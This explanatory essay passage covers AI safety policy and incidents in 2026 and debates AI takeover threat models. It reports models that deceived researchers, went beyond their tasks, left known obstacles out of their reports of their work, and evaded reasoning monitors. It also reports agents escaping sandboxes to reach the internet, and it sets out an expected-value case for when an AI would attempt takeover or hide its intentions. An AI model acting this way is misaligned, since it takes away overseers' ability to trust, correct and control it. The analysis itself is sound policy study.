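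Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It describes the aims in its safety roadmap as public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It also concedes that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen".

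In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. This is a weaker safeguard than the old pledge, because employees and outsiders could hold the company to the pledge, while the decision is now left to executives when they are under the most pressure to continue. The new policy keeps all four defenses but drops the rule that would have made Anthropic stop if they were too weak.

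OpenAI has paused training twice. In August, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it revealed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller ones to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. These pauses are some evidence that a company can slow down alone. By then, more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

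In September, after the training run that reached the internet, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

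Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

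OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and had expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

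OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model described its work to users, but in one such respect GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than the model already on sale. It may still be more honest than GPT-6.1, since these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

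These decisions show that a leading company will make real sacrifices after a visible failure. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if stopping threatened its position. Apart from the hold on its largest run, OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Its lead over other closed developers may be much shorter than four months, and fully investigating one serious incident could take months.

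### What the law requires

Legislation could take some of these choices away from the companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all target developers of frontier models.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take the most computing power to train. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report certain serious incidents within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose whether and how far they relied on outside assessors.

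The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. However, the duties apply to models on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might therefore argue that a model doing research inside the company is not yet covered. The Act's accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation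 in many cases.

For internal use, these laws mostly require companies to describe what they do. A quarterly summary could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which took days. But the requirement does make it riskier for a company to switch off a defense quietly, because doing so would contradict its own published account. The deterrent is modest, since SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. SB 53's duties also would not apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and rents servers for it, because that person has neither trained a frontier model nor earned $500 million.

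### The case for gradual change and compromise

Critics of the takeover stories doubt that there will be a moment when AI systems seize power. AI abilities may grow gradually, in many systems with different owners and aims, none able to defeat all the others. In that case, each system would for a long time do better by trading and obeying the law than by starting a fight it could lose. People would also have time to notice and correct problems.

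A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose an AI system can expect to get a share *s* of everything it wants if it keeps to the law. A takeover attempt would succeed with probability *p* and give it everything, while a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The attempt pays on average only if

*p* > *s*

If AI systems can lawfully become so rich that *s* is 99%, even a 95% chance of success is too low to justify attempting a takeover. The critics argue that the systems most able to defeat people would therefore have the least reason to try. But Alex owns nothing, and Magma collects the profits and can retrain or replace Alex. If Alex's share is 1%, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. The outcome may therefore depend on whether AI systems can own property and expect to keep it, as well as on how fast they improve. Even if they can keep property,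 competition from newer models could limit what any one system earned.

Critics also see no natural reason for all AI systems to unite against all people. Systems with different aims would have to trust one another afterwards, and by abolishing people's property rights they would have shown that such rights offer little protection. Today's models will also become obsolete, so they might want rules that protect those who can no longer compete, much as workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. However, AI systems could keep such rules among themselves and exclude people, as powerful human groups have often excluded weaker ones.

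Karnofsky replies that a balance of power fails if AI systems side with one another, and he thinks this could happen quickly. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares this to revolutions and civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together. On this view, power can change hands suddenly after accumulating for years without trouble.

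Cotra answers that correction may fail. Penalizing the misconduct that people detect may teach a model to wait, and decades of innovation take place within months in her story, which leaves few chances to try again. The second reason is the weaker one, since she thought slower progress more likely. If the change takes decades, Magma's staff could understand the work for much longer, and a government could step in after the first serious incident.

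The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is his assumption that AI systems would want to join forces. The July attack lent this assumption some support, but one company had made both of the models involved and trained them to cooperate. Nobody has comparable evidence about systems with rival owners. Both writers' arguments are also hard to test, because an AI system that is waiting to act looks the same as a harmless one.

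The 2026 incidents led to pauses, repairs and a withheld release, which the critics can cite as evidence that correction works. But the companies corrected failures that had become visible, and outsiders noticed some of the worst ones first.

A takeover could also happen gradually, without any seizure of power, because any permanent loss of human power would count. Karnofsky refers readers to *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, part of which describes such a path. People hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and slowly lose the ability to change course. Compromise protects people only while they have something that AI systems need or fear. If human work loses most of its value, people would be left with property and the law, and by then they may have put AI systems in charge of enforcing both.
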